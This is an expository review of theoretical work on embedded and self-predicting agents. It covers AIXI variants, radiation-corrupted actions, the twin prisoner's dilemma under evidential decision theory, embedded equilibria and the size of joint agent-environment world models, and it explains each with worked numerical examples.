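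The other condition, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. They conjecture that it holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues find the condition unnatural and note that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

### Self-reflective AIXI and embedded Bayesian agents

Wyeth combines these ideas in a design he calls self-reflective AIXI. It uses a single model for both actions and percepts, like joint AIXI, and treats only its present action as a free choice, like Self-AIXI. A reflective oracle ensures that the agent is among its own hypotheses, so it can learn to predict everything that happens as it follows its policy, including its own actions.

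With the oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether an agent starts with one model or two. Wyeth shows that each kind of belief gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so evidence can overcome either starting point. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that its actions and surroundings are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that its own are not.

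Meulemans and colleagues describe a family of embedded Bayesian agents that have beliefs about whole universes and differ in how they plan. One kind plans all its future actions and ignores its predictions of what it will do later. Another plans only its next k actions and predicts the rest.

An agent's predictions about itself and its surroundings converge to the truth if its prior gives some weight to the true universe. This assumption is stranger than the usual one about environments, because an agent's prior affects its actions, so changing the prior changes which universe is the true one. The paper satisfies the assumption with reflective oracles and with a new construction in which programs can query the predictor that predicts them.

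| | Beliefs about its own actions | Can an action change its beliefs about its surroundings? | Actions it treats as open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | No | All |
| Joint AIXI | Part of one model of the whole record | Yes | All |
| Self-AIXI | A separate model | No | The present one |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Part of one model of the whole record | Yes | The present one |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Part of one model of the universe | Yes | The next k, or all |

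### A robot in a radioactive room

In an example that Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some of the rooms can flip bits in its circuits and make it misbehave. Suppose cleaning such a room is worth 10 if the robot works properly and −20 if it smashes something, and each happens half the time. Entering is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the robot should stay in the corridor, which is worth 0.

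AIXI has a record of going in, smashing a valve and getting a low reward, from which it learns that smashing valves is a bad idea. It then plans to go in and not smash any valves. It values this plan at 10 because its formula assumes that it will take the best action once it is inside, so it goes back in however many valves it has smashed.

A self-predicting agent can learn from the same record that it smashes something half the time after entering such rooms. It then values entering at about −5 and stays out.

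Wyeth offers this as an improvement on an example by Nate Soares, in which an agent can get extra prizes from a box by doing a difficult calculation, but the box destroys all the prizes if the agent heats up. Soares thought AIXI could not understand this danger because it doesn't model itself as hardware. Wyeth replies that a program that controls which calculations it runs can learn that some of them are followed by heat and ruined prizes, just as it learns anything else. The real difficulty is what Wyeth calls action corruption, in which heat or radiation makes the hardware do something the program did not choose.

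Wyeth and Hutter had earlier proposed a patched version of AIXI called "hardened AIXI". At every step, it recomputes what it would have chosen at each earlier step and attributes any difference from what it actually did to the environment. This lets it handle crossed wires. If action 1 always produces action 2 and the reverse, it learns to choose 2 when it wants 1, whereas self-reflective AIXI would keep choosing 1 and getting 2. Wyeth considers self-reflective AIXI's failure acceptable, since a decision theory only has to identify the best action for an agent that is in control. An engineer might be less satisfied, because crossed wires are a fault that a robot could usefully discover and work around.

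Wyeth also shows that self-reflective AIXI's estimate for each action converges to the action's true value for an agent that will keep suffering this corruption, if two conditions hold. The environment, the policy and the pattern of corruption must all be computable by programs with access to the oracle, and the corruption must leave every action at least some fixed chance of happening. The radiation makes the agent explore, because it causes the agent to try every action now and then.

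### Playing against a copy

An agent with a single model can also use its own choice as evidence about agents that resemble it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let x be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent does, and y the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects. The expected payoff is 2x for cooperating and 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y for defecting. The agent therefore expects to do better by cooperating if x − y is more than 1/2.

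An agent that treats its choice as irrelevant to the twin's has x = y and defects. If it is sure that the twin will make the same choice, then x = 1 and y = 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Two people who merely think alike would seldom be right to treat their choices as linked closely enough to meet the threshold of 1/2.

Agents don't need to know at the start that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play the game repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each agent gives some probability to the other being a copy, and assumes that if it is not a copy, its policy is an independent draw from the same prior as the agent's own. The difference x − y then equals the agent's probability that the other is a copy, so the agent cooperates once this probability is above 1/2.

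Suppose the probability that two agents are copies starts at 0.2, and that a policy drawn from the prior has a 0.5 chance of defecting in the first round, a 0.3 chance of defecting in both of the first two and a 0.2 chance of defecting in all of the first three. Both agents defect in round one. This has probability 0.5 if they are copies, since only one policy is drawn, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are independent. The odds that they are copies become 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.25, a probability of 33%. The probability rises to 45% after a second round of defection and 56% after a third. Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on.

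If the prior gave a probability of 0.3 to policies that always defect against a defector, the agents' confidence that they were copies would level off at about 45%, and they would defect forever. Whether they cooperate therefore depends heavily on the probability they initially give to being copies. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this probability should be high, because a prior that favours simplicity gives more weight to shorter descriptions, and the description of a universe with two identical agents is only about half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

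One measure of how strongly an agent's beliefs link it to its surroundings is the probability of a policy and an environment occurring together, divided by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose the agent gives 10% to having a certain policy, 10% to facing an opponent with that policy, and 6% to both. The product is 1%, so the agent considers the combination six times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. If this ratio is 1 for every pair of policy and environment, the embedded agent behaves exactly as a dualistic one would.

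A dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate, but its cooperation rests on a false belief about causes. If its hypotheses include an environment that copies its action, a run of matching moves makes that hypothesis more likely, and the agent cooperates because it thinks its choice causes the other agent's. It is also harder to justify giving such an environment much prior weight.

All this assumes EDT. A CDT agent that knew it was facing a copy would still defect, because its choice has no effect on the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using EDT. It makes cooperation possible, and it fits today's AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent the effect of an intervention. The second reason gives us grounds to expect that AI systems will use EDT, but it doesn't show that they should.

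### Equilibria for agents that resemble each other

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Cooperation between twins is not a Nash equilibrium, because a twin that defected while the other cooperated would get 3 instead of 2. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium that don't assume the others' policies stay the same.

A subjective embedded equilibrium has two conditions:

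- each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including what its actions tell it about the others;
- those beliefs match what actually happens when everyone follows their policies.

The second condition does not cover actions that nobody takes. If both twins always cooperate, the probability that one defects given that the other does is 0/0. The definition therefore treats an agent's beliefs as the limit of beliefs that give every action positive probability. Suppose a twin gives probability 0.99 to both cooperating and 0.01 to both defecting. Given that it defects, it is certain that the other twin does too. This stays true as the 0.01 shrinks toward zero, so it also holds in the limit, and cooperation remains the best response.

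In a subjective equilibrium, each agent has its own beliefs, which may differ from the other agents' beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, all the agents use the same probabilities for what would happen if one of them departed from its policy. These probabilities come from outside the agents and reflect how they are actually related, for example by sharing genes or code. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria lead to behaviour that no embedded equilibrium can produce.

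Cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if the shared probabilities treat the twins as copies. If the probabilities treat them as independent, mutual defection is an embedded equilibrium, as is every other Nash equilibrium. Whoever applies the definition must therefore decide what would happen if a twin defected, which is the hardest question and the one on which EDT and CDT disagree.

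The paper proves that embedded agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games where they know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, if their priors give weight to the true universe and rule out no history. If they all have the same beliefs, their play also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

Much less can be guaranteed when agents have to learn what their actions lead to. Any deterministic policies, however foolish, form a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its habits would be catastrophic. The value of the information it would gain by exploring is then too small to outweigh the disaster it expects, so it never changes its habits and never sees anything that contradicts the belief.

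### Sink or swim

The belief that stops an agent from exploring can be about the agent itself. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to get from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, drowning is worth −100 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent is 85% sure that it would swim, jumping is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it stays put. It would jump only if it were more than 91% sure. In fact it would swim, and knowing this would be worth 10 to it. But it can find out only by jumping, so the information is not free and Good's theorem doesn't help.

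An agent that plans its whole future avoids this problem. It treats swimming as a choice that it will make correctly, so it jumps and swims. But it would reason the same way, and would still jump, if cold water sometimes disabled its limbs. If it sank 20% of the time, jumping would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

| | It would always swim | It would sink 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plans every action | Jumps and gets 10 | Expects 10, jumps and gets −12 on average |
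| Treats only the present action as open, and is 85% sure it would swim | Stays and gets 0 | Stays and gets 0 |

This agent would jump into the water if it treated its next two actions as open, since both jumping and swimming would then be up to it. That wouldn't be enough if the crossing took ten strokes and the agent doubted that it would make the third. It also wouldn't help if the agent's limbs failed on the second action. The more actions an agent treats as open, the further it trusts itself without evidence. The right number depends on how reliable the agent is, which is one of the things it is trying to learn.

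The example also shows what is wrong with the second condition in the Self-AIXI theorem. Roughly, the condition requires that the agent's play after an action it avoids be not much further from the best possible than its play after the actions it takes. To meet it, the swimmer would already have to know that it would swim if it jumped. Wyeth says the condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

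### A theorem that broke

Wyeth tried to replace this with something clearer. According to his theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment has a nearly optimal policy if it is almost certain what its environment is like and almost certain that it will keep choosing by its own one-step rule. The agent would not also have to assume that it acts well.

Wyeth now marks this theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate actions it never takes. He suggests that a special type of reflective oracle might fix this, but he doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

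The swimmer can be nearly certain of the truth about itself and still make the same mistake as the agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had hit it. Suppose the swimmer is 99% sure that it follows its rule and that the rule tells it to stay on the island. It assigns the other 1% to being a damaged agent that jumps half the time and always sinks. Only the damaged agent ever jumps, so if the swimmer supposes that it jumps, it concludes that it is damaged and will drown. Jumping therefore looks disastrous, so the rule does tell it to stay, which makes its 99% belief true. The result is the same if the 1% is replaced by a millionth.

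An agent that read its own source code could end up in the same position. It might become almost sure of its next action, and EDT has to divide by zero to evaluate an act of probability zero. Wyeth points out that self-reflective AIXI avoids this because its predictor gives every finite history a nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues require the same of their agents and call it a "grain of uncertainty". An agent can do this by giving a little weight to a universe in which everything happens at random.

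This makes the numbers well defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has read its code and concluded that it will take the five. It still assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a random universe, where it is equally likely to take either bill and the payment is equally likely to be $0, $1, $5 or $10. It could take the ten only in that universe, so it expects taking the ten to pay $4, the average payment there. It therefore takes the $5, as it predicted. Wyeth considers it an open problem what actually happens to such an agent as learning drives the probabilities of some of its actions towards zero.

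### How large a model with the agent in it has to be

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) show in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that a model that includes the agent can be much smaller than a model of the environment alone. They compare the smallest model that can predict observations from any series of actions, the smallest that can predict actions from any series of observations, and the smallest that can predict the record that the agent and the environment produce together.

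In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can reset the bit with a fair coin toss or hold it unchanged, and after either action it gets a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose the readings are right 90% of the time. After a reset and one reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 90%. If the agent then holds the bit and reads another 1, the probability rises to 98.8%, and after a third 1 it is 99.9%. An agent that can hold the bit indefinitely can keep reaching new probabilities, so a complete model of this environment needs infinitely many states.

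Suppose the agent is a simple controller that resets the bit, holds it once or twice and then resets it again. It never holds the bit many times in a row, and a model of the controller and the environment together needs only five states. This is consistent with an agent being unable to store a complete description of itself, because the small model predicts what the controller and environment will do without describing everything that goes on inside them.

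The small model leaves out whatever the agent doesn't do. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model always determines a model of the environment, but only for actions the agent might take. Any other action leads to a single extra state that stands for "this does not happen", after which the model predicts nothing. The controller's model doesn't predict what the controller would see if it held the bit a third time, and the controller would need that prediction to decide whether to change its routine.

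The same is true of models that a machine learns from records of an agent's behaviour. A compact representation inside a neural network may describe the loop between an agent and its surroundings rather than the surroundings themselves. Baltieri and colleagues therefore advise researchers looking for a "world model" in a network to ask first which of the three jobs that model does.
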